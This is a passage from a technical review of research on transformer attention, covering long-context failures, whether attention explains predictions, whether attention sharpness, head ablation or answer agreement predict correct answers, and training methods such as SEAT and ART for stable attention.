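They then replaced the essays with spaces, which contain almost nothing to distract a model. In one example, the prompt gives $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$. When the problem and the question are close together, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces between them, it correctly works out that $x_2$ is 100, then says the value of $x_2$ is missing and stops without answering.

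The average effect of length was negative, but length didn't harm every commercial model on every task. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 7.0 percentage points from 87.8%, but it made no errors in adding variables. Gemini's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose by 6.2 points.

Reciting a passage in one run doesn't prove that the model attended to it while solving the problem in another. Du and colleagues addressed this by masking the irrelevant tokens, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount, even though the only remaining difference from the short prompt was the distance between the evidence and the question.

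This rules out distraction by the irrelevant tokens, but not a problem with attention. Llama and Mistral, the two openly available models in the study, use position only when they calculate attention scores. Increasing the distance can therefore affect the answer only by first changing how some heads divide their attention among the remaining tokens. In the task with 50 variables, a head could give all of its weight to the evidence and still favour the wrong three variables. The experiment shows that keeping attention within the relevant passage isn't enough, but it doesn't show that models fail when attention is on exactly the right tokens.

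Moving the evidence next to the question didn't prevent the fall in accuracy. Having the model recite the evidence first and then solve the problem from a new, short prompt did help. This improved GPT-4o's results on RULER, a benchmark of long prompts, by up to 4%.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers were already arguing about how closely attention weights and outputs are connected. Most of the argument concerned BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, with a single layer of attention on top. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether such a model's prediction would change if it attended to different words.

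They kept the network's vectors for the words fixed and changed only the weights, which isolates the second sum in the decomposition above. For a classifier with two possible answers, the prediction depends on the weighted average

$$\sum_i p_i\,(\theta \cdot h_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for word $i$ and $\theta$ is a learned vector that turns it into a single number. Suppose three words have numbers of 1, 1 and 0. The weights (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.9, 0.1) both give 0.9, so the prediction is identical even though the model is attending mainly to a different word.

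Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights at random 100 times for each text. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the predicted probabilities by a total variation distance of at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They often succeeded. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". Weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same 0.01 probability that the review was positive, and shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006.

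One exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where moving the model's attention away from the original words often changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model's attention component is trained together with the rest of the model, so replacing the attention weights by hand breaks a connection the model depends on. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and many different sets of 179 weights can produce the same prediction. Finding alternative weights for one review doesn't show that any trained model would produce them.

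Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether learned attention improved performance on these tasks. They trained models with attention spread evenly across tokens and measured F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On one set of news articles, F1 was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with even attention. They argued that results on such a task can't settle the dispute, because the model doesn't need attention to do it. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 with learned attention to 0.706 with even attention, so learned attention mattered more there.

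They next trained complete models to copy the original model's predictions while attending differently. On film reviews, one such model's attention had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the original, out of a maximum of 0.693, and its F1 was 0.906, compared with the original's 0.902. Jointly trained weights could still produce very different attention, although the difference was less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's search.

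But the alternative weights were usually less informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word independently of its neighbours. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently contained some information about which words were useful.

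Jain and Wallace found that a model's prediction can stay the same when its attention weights change a lot, so a high weight on a word doesn't prove that the prediction depends on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that learned weights can still contain useful information about the task. Neither paper shows that attention to the right words produces the right answer. Jain and Wallace compared each new prediction with the model's original one, which could have been wrong.

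Tutek and Šnajder (2020) suggested a reason for the disagreement in *Staying True to Your Word*. A recurrent network's vector for a word also contains information from the rest of the text, and training on a classification task doesn't require the vector to preserve the word itself. A high weight at the position of "waste" may therefore add very little information about "waste". They proposed training the network to keep each vector close to the one for the original word, for example by penalising the squared distance between them. The same concern applies to transformers, but these experiments didn't test them.

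More recently, *AnswerMap* (2026) deleted the part of an image that an explanation identified as important and checked whether the model changed its answer. On questions about text in photographs that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly, deleting the eighth of the image with the most attention changed 18.8% of the answers, even using attention from the best layer. Deleting a random eighth changed 8.2%. The paper's own method asks the model whether the relevant item is visible in each of 16 strips of the image. Deleting the area this method identified changed 53.4% of the answers.

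*AnswerMap* also had the model point to an object and checked whether attention was high there. It was lower than at a random location in most comparisons, with an AUC of 0.38. This seems to conflict with the 0.79 to 0.85 that Liu and colleagues found, but they combined several layers, filtered out isolated patches with very high attention, and compared the result with boxes drawn by people. The filter may matter a lot, because attention sinks can put high weights on irrelevant image patches.

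The deletion test can miss input the model used if the same information appears elsewhere. For example, if a shop's name appears on both its sign and its door, deleting the sign may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used the sign.

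## How well do attention measures predict correct answers?

In tests, text models were right more often when their attention was sharper, but for three models that answer questions about images, sharpness predicted correct answers no better than guessing. Agreement across repeated samples is a better predictor, although about 9% of unanimous answers in one study were wrong.

The studies below measure how spread out attention is, where it falls, how much a prediction depends on particular heads, or how often the answer changes. None of them tests attention stability itself. A direct test would edit each question, measure how much each head's attention shifts, and check whether answers are correct more often when attention shifts less.

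### Sharpness in text models

To calculate HeadEntropy, Ostmeier and colleagues average the trace of the softmax Jacobian, which is higher for more diffuse patterns, over a stretch of text such as the answer. This gives one value $\bar H_k$ for each head $k$. Then they average over all $m$ heads and reverse the sign:

$$g = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \bar H_k$$

A higher $g$ predicts a correct answer. The sign was chosen before any data were examined, because wrong answers were expected to come with more diffuse attention. The score requires no training.

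They tested it on three Qwen3 models, Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows its AUROC averaged over the models, alongside the AUROCs of three other scores that need no training. The single-layer score comes from LLM-Check, an earlier method. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. Lookback Lens compares the attention on the context with the attention on newly written tokens.

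| Dataset | HeadEntropy | Single-layer attention score | Token entropy | Lookback Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, from memory) | 0.693 | 0.659 | 0.609 | 0.719 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several passages) | 0.668 | 0.616 | 0.657 | 0.596 |
| MedMCQA (medical multiple choice) | 0.806 | 0.721 | 0.684 | 0.596 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.632 | 0.549 | 0.578 | 0.645 |
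| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.700 | 0.376 |
| Average | 0.736 | 0.685 | 0.646 | 0.586 |

An average AUROC of 0.736 is better than guessing, but it leaves many wrong answers with sharper attention than right ones.

Lookback Lens, a rough measure of where attention falls, did slightly better than HeadEntropy on TriviaQA and FEVER. It scored 0.376 on mathematics, which means that attention to the question tended to be lower for correct answers, perhaps because a good solution builds on its own earlier steps.

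The results also varied a lot between models. HeadEntropy averaged 0.80 to 0.82 on the Qwen3 models and 0.733 on Gemma, but only 0.536 on Llama, where token entropy reached 0.723. Llama was the only model that didn't write out its reasoning before answering, but Ostmeier and colleagues don't establish why HeadEntropy scored low on it.

One possible reason is that HeadEntropy may work partly by detecting long reasoning. Models often write more reasoning when a question is hard, and the trace tends to rise with the number of tokens available. Detecting long reasoning would not help with a model that writes none. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal length would test this explanation.

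Llama's attention contains information about correctness. Ostmeier and colleagues trained a logistic regression to weight each head separately, and it reached 0.879 on TriviaQA with Llama. The plain average across heads loses most of this information, either because only some heads contain it or because sharp attention goes with right answers in some heads and wrong answers in others.

Across all models, this kind of trained probe averaged an AUROC of 0.867 when tested on the dataset it was trained on. On a different dataset, its AUROC fell by 0.131, to about the level of the untrained average. The probe's advantage therefore came from learning what correct answers look like on one kind of question.

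Other probes lost more, with drops of 0.176 for Lookback Lens and 0.299 for a probe that used hidden states, the vectors that a model passes from layer to layer. The paper gives conflicting figures for the hidden-state probe on new datasets, 0.739 in the main text and 0.62 in an appendix. It is therefore unclear whether untrained HeadEntropy matches that probe, as the abstract claims, or clearly beats it.

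The trained HeadEntropy probe also did worse on medical questions when the models chose their words more randomly. Llama's accuracy fell from 50% to 18% and Qwen3-8B's from 39% to 12%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.94 to 0.70 for Qwen3-8B. Ostmeier and colleagues attribute the drop in AUROC to the unreliable answers rather than the score. But it is still a weakness, because a score for catching wrong answers is most useful when there are many of them.

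### Sharpness in models that answer questions about images

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answer about an image is more trustworthy when its attention concentrates on one region, as people often assume. The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiments with the same main figures, so the two papers count as one study.

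For each layer, the attention on each image patch was averaged over all heads and all answer tokens. One measure was the entropy of this average, which is low when attention is concentrated. Another was the number of separate clusters formed by the most attended patches.

Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of clusters. The 95% confidence intervals exclude correlations stronger than about 0.05 in either direction, so the study was large enough to detect a moderate one.

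The table shows the AUROC of several methods for predicting correctness on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in an image.

| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and clusters of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Probe trained on hidden states | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

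Mann and colleagues examined individual LLaVA answers to see why sharpness was uninformative. In about 15% of the errors they examined, attention was concentrated on the relevant object. For example, the model attended only to the chair but answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair. In about 22% of the correct answers, attention was scattered. Most of these were questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, where the evidence can be spread across the image. Sharp attention helps with some questions and scattered attention with others, so the two effects can cancel out.

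Counting questions show a similar problem with clusters. For a picture of three baseball players, LLaVA's attention formed the desired three clusters, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. A measure that treats several clusters as a sign of confusion would flag this answer for the wrong reason and would also flag a correct answer of three.

The attended patches still mattered to the answers. Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Hiding a random 30% would probably lower it somewhat too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the attended patches. But they show that a model can depend on what it attends to even when the shape of its attention doesn't predict whether its answer is correct.

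They also trained classifiers on attention, using answers labelled right or wrong. A classifier that received 11 summary features, such as entropy and the number of clusters, was right 52–55% of the time, close to guessing. A neural network that received LLaVA's complete attention map from all 32 layers reached an AUROC of 0.725. The network may have done better because the complete map includes where the attention falls, which the summaries mostly leave out, but the two tests also used different data and different kinds of classifier.

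The hidden-state probes did much better than attention for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, but they need labelled answers, and their advantage didn't hold everywhere. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, the probability PaliGemma assigned to its answer scored 0.892 and the probe 0.795. The exact figures may not be reliable, because the probe's score for PaliGemma on another benchmark, LLaVA-Bench, is 0.834 in one paper and 0.738 in the other.

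### Where attention falls

Entropy and the number of clusters don't measure whether attention is on the right part of the image. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-VL-8B, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (*VAttnPO*, 2026) tested the location of attention separately from its spread.

They chose 200 image questions that the model had answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, which gave them 771 correct and 658 incorrect responses. For each question, they fed the model the correct answer and recorded which image patches it attended to while processing that answer, and used this as the reference pattern. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the reference pattern and the model's attention at each token of its own responses.

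Incorrect responses were further from the reference on average. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the reference's weights among patches, which kept it exactly as sharp but put the weights on the wrong patches. The gap in distance between correct and incorrect responses then almost disappeared.

To see why this test is informative, suppose the reference for four patches is (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and the shuffled version is (0.10, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10).

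| Attention during the response | Divergence from reference | Divergence from shuffled reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp, on the right patch: 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0 | 0.253 |
| Sharp, on the wrong patch: 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Diffuse: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

If attention in incorrect responses is just as sharp but on the wrong patch, shuffling removes the gap, because both kinds of response are then 0.253 from the reference. If it is more diffuse, a gap remains after shuffling, with correct responses at 0.253 and incorrect ones at 0.105. The result therefore suggests that correct and incorrect responses differed in where attention fell but not much in how spread out it was.

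In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues identified the reasoning tokens that attended most to the fifth of patches with the most weight in the reference. Blocking these tokens lowered the probability of the model's original answer more than blocking other tokens at similar positions. This was true for both correct and incorrect responses, so the reasoning tokens that attend most to the relevant region influence the answer whether or not it is right.

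The reference comes from the model's own attention rather than from people marking the image, so it may not match the true evidence. The comparison may also partly reflect wording, because the reference comes from tokens that state the correct option, and a correct response ends by stating the same option. The gap was largest at the last token, as shared wording would predict. But correct responses were closer to the reference at every stage, which similar wording at the end can't explain.

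Calculating this measure requires the correct answer, so it can't replace an answer key for live questions. It also covers only one layer of one model.

### Removing attention heads

Another approach is to remove some heads and see whether the model's prediction changes. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called ASMI in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*. They reasoned that if several heads carry the information for an answer, removing a few shouldn't change the prediction, whereas a prediction that depends on a single head is fragile.

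The model first writes its answer normally. ASMI then sets each head's output to zero with a probability of 15% in one layer a little past the middle, which removes about five heads if the layer has 32. It does this 40 times with different random choices, each time recording the model's probabilities for each token of the same answer. The attention weights in that layer don't change, so ASMI measures how much the prediction depends on what particular heads contribute, not attention stability.

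Let $p_t^{(s)}$ be the model's probabilities for token $t$ in run $s$, let $\bar p_t$ be their average over all $S$ runs, and let $H$ be the entropy. The disagreement between runs is

$$\mathrm{MI}_t = H(\bar p_t) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\big(p_t^{(s)}\big)$$

This score is called mutual information because it measures how much we would learn about the next token from knowing which heads were missing. Suppose two runs each give "Bangkok" and "Paris" a probability of 0.5. The model is unsure, but the missing heads make no difference, so the score is 0. If one run instead gives "Bangkok" 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, and the other gives the reverse, the average is still 0.5 each, with an entropy of 0.69. Each run has an entropy of only 0.33, so the score is about 0.37. With two runs, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence applied to the model's predictions instead of its attention.

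The main version of the score also reduces the disagreement when the competing tokens have similar meanings, such as "sleep" and "sleeping". It then averages the result over the answer.

Kim and colleagues predicted that the score would work best when the answer is in a passage in the model's input, because attention heads have to carry the answer from there. They expected it to work less well for facts learned in training, because other research suggests that the feed-forward networks store such facts. They tested both cases with the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well a score ranks wrong answers ahead of right ones for removal. The ratio is 0 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one.

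Each cell below shows the figure for ASMI, then the figure for the simplest alternative, the probability the model gave to its whole answer. The models answered TriviaQA from memory and the other three sets from a passage.

| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.52 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.66 / 0.48 | 0.66 / 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.70 |
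| Llama-2-7B | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.83 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.78 |

ASMI did better than answer probability in ten of the twelve cases with a passage, though often by very little. It did worse or no better on all four tests from memory, but its scores there are still well above 0, so it does identify wrong answers. Answer probability also takes no extra computation. Some alternatives were stronger than this table suggests. Compared with the best of 17 alternatives in each case, the best version of ASMI tied or led in eight of the twelve cases with a passage, and the lead was statistically significant in only three.

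The score was most useful for answers the model was confident about. On BabiQA, a set of simple artificial stories, Qwen3-4B got 31% of its confident but fragile answers wrong, compared with 10% of its confident and robust answers. Kim and colleagues then took the more confident half of the answers and discarded the most fragile half of those. This reduced the error rate from 16.0% to 5.6% on BabiQA and from 13.6% to 7.2% on CoQA. Discarding the same number of answers by the entropy of the model's predictions reduced it only to 9.2% and 10.8%. On TriviaQA, entropy did slightly better, with an error rate of 13.3% compared with 14.7%.

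The ASMI score helped only with confident answers. Kim and colleagues found that adding it to answer probability and entropy in a single model for ranking all the answers made no measurable difference.

They also tried to confirm the role of the passage by removing it from the SQuAD questions. ASMI scored 0.034 below answer probability with the passage and 0.054 below without it. Only the second difference was statistically significant, which they take as support for their prediction. But the two differences are close and their confidence intervals overlap a great deal, so this is weak evidence that removing the passage made ASMI worse. The comparison between datasets is stronger evidence, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

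Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests why the score adds little for remembered facts. They removed the most important heads for tokens with high ASMI scores and counted how often the predicted token changed. When they removed two or more heads, it changed most often on TriviaQA. Predictions from memory were therefore fragile, but their fragility was less closely related to errors than it was for questions with a passage. If the model needs these heads to retrieve a fact stored elsewhere in it, removing them can disrupt a correct memory as easily as a false one.

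Llama-2 shows the opposite problem on BabiQA, where removing attention heads barely changed its predictions, whether they were right or wrong. ASMI's score fell to 0.27, while answer probability scored 0.58.

### Stable answers

The simplest check is to ask the model the same question several times. Mann and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the most common one. That count correlated with correctness at 0.43, far above any correlation they found for the shape of attention.

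Agreement among all ten answers is a useful sign that they are correct. Unanimous answers were right 90.8% of the time, while LLaVA was right on 67.6% of its questions overall and PaliGemma on 78.6%. But when a unanimous answer was wrong, sampling more answers would probably just repeat the error. The check also takes about ten times as much computation as answering once.

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) edited the input rather than sampling repeatedly from the same one. They altered each image in 27 ways, including shifting it sideways by up to 16 pixels, cropping or padding it, rotating it by 30 degrees and adding a line of text. They also reworded the questions and translated them into 11 languages. Shifting one photograph by two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" from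 yes to no.

In tests of five open models, a single edit to an image changed the answer 4–9% of the time. But 23–52% of images, depending on the model, had at least one edit that changed the answer. How stable an answer looks therefore depends on how many edits a researcher tries, since an answer that stays the same after one edit might change when 27 are tried.

Some of the edits were not entirely harmless. The added text, which included instructions such as "Answer 'No'", changed GPT-4o's answer at least once on 92% of images. Shifting the image sideways is a fairer test. It changed the answer on 19% of images for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both of which are now old models.

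Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude in their abstract that questions with stable answers are "consistently far more likely to be answered correctly". They also report that the stability of small open models helps predict whether much larger commercial models answer correctly. One sentence in their introduction appears to contradict the abstract by describing a "negative correlation" between stability and accuracy. That sentence probably refers to instability, because they measure stability by the entropy of the answers, which is higher when answers are less stable.

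A likely explanation for the second finding is that some questions are easier for nearly every model, and easy questions get both stable and correct answers. The finding can't come from anything inside the larger model, because the stability was observed in a different model.

### Why the results differ

Ostmeier and colleagues found that sharpness was informative and Mann and colleagues found that it wasn't, but they measured different things. HeadEntropy calculates the spread of each head's attention and then averages the results. The image study averaged the heads' attention before calculating the spread, which can hide how sharp each head is. For example, if one head puts all its weight on the first of two patches and another puts it all on the second, both heads are perfectly sharp, but their average is an even (0.5, 0.5).

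The two studies also measured attention over different tokens. HeadEntropy includes every token a head can attend to. The image study used only image patches and rescaled their weights to sum to one, which discards how much attention the model gave to the image as a whole. Attention could therefore look just as concentrated in a model that gives the image almost no weight as in one that gives it a lot.

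The choice of heads and layers also matters, as Llama's results with and without a trained probe show. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that attention to images matched the marked evidence better when they used only the best tenth of layers.

The tasks also differ in what they require of attention. A question about one detail in a picture calls for narrower attention than a question about the weather in it. Questions about a passage require heads to find the answer in the text, while questions from memory depend more on other parts of the model. Among HeadEntropy's datasets, FEVER, where the model chooses from a few fixed labels, is probably the closest match to the image study. HeadEntropy scored lowest on FEVER, at 0.632.

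Question difficulty could account for much of the success of any of these scores. If hard questions make attention more diffuse and also lead to more errors, sharpness will predict correctness even if it has no effect on the answer. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A score is high for every easy question and low for every hard one, but within each group it is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

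$$\frac{90}{120}\cdot\frac{70}{80} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{90}{120}\cdot\frac{10}{80} + \frac{30}{120}\cdot\frac{70}{80}\right) \approx 0.81$$

This AUROC is higher than HeadEntropy's average of 0.736, even though the score behind it only distinguishes hard questions from easy ones. Ostmeier and colleagues calculated HeadEntropy's AUROC separately for each dataset, so differences between datasets didn't inflate it, but differences in difficulty between questions in the same dataset could still have done so.

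A score like this is still useful for deciding which answers a person should check, but not for choosing between two answers to the same question. It would also be much less useful on a set of questions that were all equally hard.

Kim and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by testing whether ASMI still predicted errors after they accounted for the model's confidence and entropy, which also tend to reflect difficulty. It did so slightly in five of six tests with a passage, where the remaining signal had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60. On TriviaQA, the remaining signal was no better than guessing. Zheng and colleagues controlled for difficulty more directly by comparing correct and incorrect responses to the same question. They found a difference in where the model attended, which a score based only on sharpness cannot detect.

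## Does training for stable attention make a model more accurate?

Training for stability has made some models much more accurate on inputs designed to fool them, but its effect on ordinary inputs has been mixed. Steadier attention may not be the reason for the gains, because the methods below mostly reward a stable output, which a model can produce even when its attention weights change.

### How stability becomes a training target

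Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is higher when its answers are worse. To encourage stability, a researcher can add a penalty for how much the model's behaviour changes when something disturbs it:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{change}$$

$\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises changes in attention. Suppose one model has a task loss of 0.20 and a change of 0.30, and a second has a task loss of 0.25 and a change of 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 0.23 and 0.255, so training favours the first model, which gives better answers. With $\lambda = 1$, the totals are 0.50 and 0.30, so training favours the second, which is more stable.

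Adversarial training instead searches for a small perturbation that makes the model's answer worse, then trains the model to answer correctly despite it. The perturbation can be applied to the word vectors or directly to the attention weights. Neither version rewards stable attention. With perturbed word vectors, the model is rewarded for a correct answer even if its attention has to change to produce it. If the attention weights are perturbed, the model could still answer correctly by giving every token a similar value vector, so that the weights hardly matter.

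### SEAT

In 2022, Hu and colleagues proposed a formal definition of stable attention, called SEAT (Stable and Explainable Attention). They studied text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network or BERT, so their results concern that added layer, not the attention heads inside BERT.

Let $w$ be the ordinary model's attention weights for a text $x$, let $\tilde w$ be the replacement weights, and let $y(x,w)$ be the prediction. For every text, SEAT requires that:

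- the prediction stays close to the ordinary model's, $D_1(y(x,\tilde w),\, y(x,w)) \le \gamma$
- the top-$k$ overlap between $\tilde w$ and $w$ is at least $\beta$
- small changes to the new weights barely affect the prediction, $D_2(y(x,\tilde w),\, y(x,\tilde w+\delta)) \le \alpha$ whenever $\lVert\delta\rVert \le R$.

$D_1$ and $D_2$ measure the difference between two predictions. The last condition, the one for stability, concerns how the output changes when the attention weights are perturbed. It doesn't compare the attention on a text with the attention on an edited version. Hu and colleagues reason that edits disturb the attention weights, so a model that tolerates any small disturbance of the weights should tolerate edits too. But an edit also changes the vectors that the weights combine, which the condition holds fixed.

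They turned the three conditions into one objective:

$$\min_{\tilde w}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_1\big(y(x,\tilde w),y(x,w)\big) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{top-}k}(w,\tilde w) + \lambda_1 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le R} D_2\big(y(x,\tilde w),y(x,\tilde w+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

An inner search looks for the $\delta$ that changes the prediction most, and an outer step then adjusts $\tilde w$ to reduce the total. Top-$k$ overlap changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. $L_{\text{top-}k}$ replaces it with the differences between the two patterns' weights on their top $k$ tokens. The experiments used $k = 7$, about a third of the average sentence length in three of the four datasets.

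No term in SEAT's training objective uses the correct answer. SEAT learns to copy the ordinary model's predictions and the words that model attends to most, including any mistakes. If the ordinary model attends to "Paris" when the evidence is "Bangkok", the objective penalises SEAT for attending to "Bangkok" instead.

The table gives the full results for the film review mentioned earlier, after "film" became "movie" and "horrible" became "terrible". Before these changes, all four models were 99.9% confident that the review was negative.

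| Training | Change in attention (Jensen–Shannon) | Prediction after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.012 | 59.2% positive |
| Adversarial, on words | 0.014 | 99.9% negative |
| Adversarial, on attention | 0.004 | 56.8% positive |
| SEAT | 0.00000008 | 98.9% negative |

The prediction stayed the same with training on words but not with training on attention, even though attention moved more with training on words. This is only one example, but Hu and colleagues found a similar contrast across whole datasets. For the results in the next table, they added slight noise to one word's vector in BERT models. The two "change" columns show averages over the four datasets, and the other columns show F1 on unaltered text.

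| Training | Change in attention | Change in prediction | Emotion | Film reviews (SST) | Hate speech | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.019 | 2.25 | 0.721 | 0.912 | 0.493 | 0.845 |
| Adversarial, on words | 0.258 | 0.05 | 0.694 | 0.900 | 0.554 | 0.826 |
| Adversarial, on attention | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.707 | 0.907 | 0.510 | 0.818 |
| SEAT | 0.0000008 | 0.02 | 0.713 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.841 |

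On all four datasets, training on attention gave steadier attention but less steady predictions than training on words. The sizes of the prediction changes are hard to interpret, because the paper defines them as total variation distances, which can't exceed 1. The figures for word replacement are even less reliable, because for every method except ordinary training, the stability figures are identical whether one, two or three words change.

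SEAT almost eliminated the change in attention, but its F1 was slightly lower than the ordinary model's on three datasets and higher only on hate speech. Most of these differences are too small to show which model is more accurate. The ordinary recurrent network's F1 on unaltered SST reviews is 0.811 in one table and 0.767 in another. Hu and colleagues also used test scores to decide when to stop training, which can make results look better than they would be on new text.

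They then removed terms from the objective. On SST with BERT, the stability term alone reduced the change in prediction from 2.617 to 0.056, but the change in attention only from 0.140 to 0.114. This fits the definition, in which the stability condition concerns the output. The top-$k$ term alone reduced the change in attention to 0.006. F1 stayed between 0.907 and 0.912 throughout. The three figures for the top-$k$ term alone are identical to those for adversarial training on attention in another table, so one set may be a copying error.

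### The Attention-Regularized Transformer

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, penalised how strongly an attention head's output responds to its input. Let $Z_{if}$ be entry $f$ of the head's output at position $i$, and let $X_{jg}$ be entry $g$ of the input vector at position $j$. Their Attention Sensitivity Tensor $A$ sets an upper limit on each response over all allowed inputs:

$$\left|\frac{\partial Z_{if}}{\partial X_{jg}}\right| \le A_{ifjg}$$

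The Attention-Regularized Transformer (ART) adds up these limits in every layer and trains on

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,f,j,g} A_{ifjg}$$

A head's output depends on the values as well as the attention weights, so the penalty applies even if the attention pattern is perfectly stable. The model can also reduce the penalty by shrinking the values, without making the weights more stable.

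The researchers tested BERT models on film reviews from IMDB and on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger) change up to 40% of a text, searching for synonyms, other plausible words or typos that make the model fail. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and training | Unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
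|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| IMDB, ART | 91.9 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 78.3 |
| QNLI, ordinary | 90.6 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| QNLI, ART | 90.7 | 64.5 | 43.4 | 42.3 |

ART made these models far more accurate under attack and barely changed their accuracy otherwise. It also added little training time. A pass through the IMDB training data took 4.52 minutes with ART, compared with 4.48 for ordinary training and 45.56 for a standard form of adversarial training.

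The results on images are less consistent. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy with ordinary training first, then accuracy with ART. The attack takes two steps and changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

| Model | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked | Imagenette, unaltered | Imagenette, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
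| ViT-S | 87.1 → 85.1 | 22.4 → 48.3 | 63.5 → 62.2 | 7.0 → 26.3 | 94.2 → 99.2 | 48.0 → 62.0 |
| DeiT-Ti | 86.4 → 82.3 | 14.5 → 42.0 | 62.8 → 56.8 | 2.4 → 21.5 | 90.0 → 97.2 | 13.0 → 43.6 |
| ConViT-Ti | 87.8 → 97.1 | 20.3 → 49.6 | 64.7 → 85.7 | 5.0 → 14.2 | 93.2 → 98.8 | 40.8 → 66.0 |

According to the abstract, ART maintains or improves accuracy on unaltered inputs, but accuracy fell in four of these nine cases. ConViT-Ti's gain of 21 points on CIFAR-100 is surprisingly large for a penalty on sensitivity and may reflect another difference in training.

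Some of the improvement under attack could also be misleading. On CIFAR-10, ViT-S gained 26 points against the two-step attack but only 6 against a one-step version, even though Bouri and colleagues argue that ART should help less against multi-step attacks. Both attacks use the model's gradients, which a penalty on sensitivity can shrink. This may make an attack fail without making the model much more robust.

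They also calculated how much noise each prediction could withstand. Their "certified accuracy" is the share of predictions that provably stay the same, which on IMDB was 99.4% at the lowest noise level. The model is right on only 91.9% of reviews, so some of those stable predictions must be wrong. The proof also has a gap, because it limits how far the chosen answer's score can fall but not how far another answer's score can rise.

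The penalty did fall. In one layer of ViT-S, the sum of the limits dropped from 833 to 0.04. However, the tensor covers the weighted sum of the values but not the matrix that multiplies it afterwards. If the values became a thousand times smaller and that matrix a thousand times larger, the penalty would be much lower but the layer's output would be the same. Comparing attention patterns before and after an attack would show whether attention had become more stable, but Bouri and colleagues report only the sensitivity limits.

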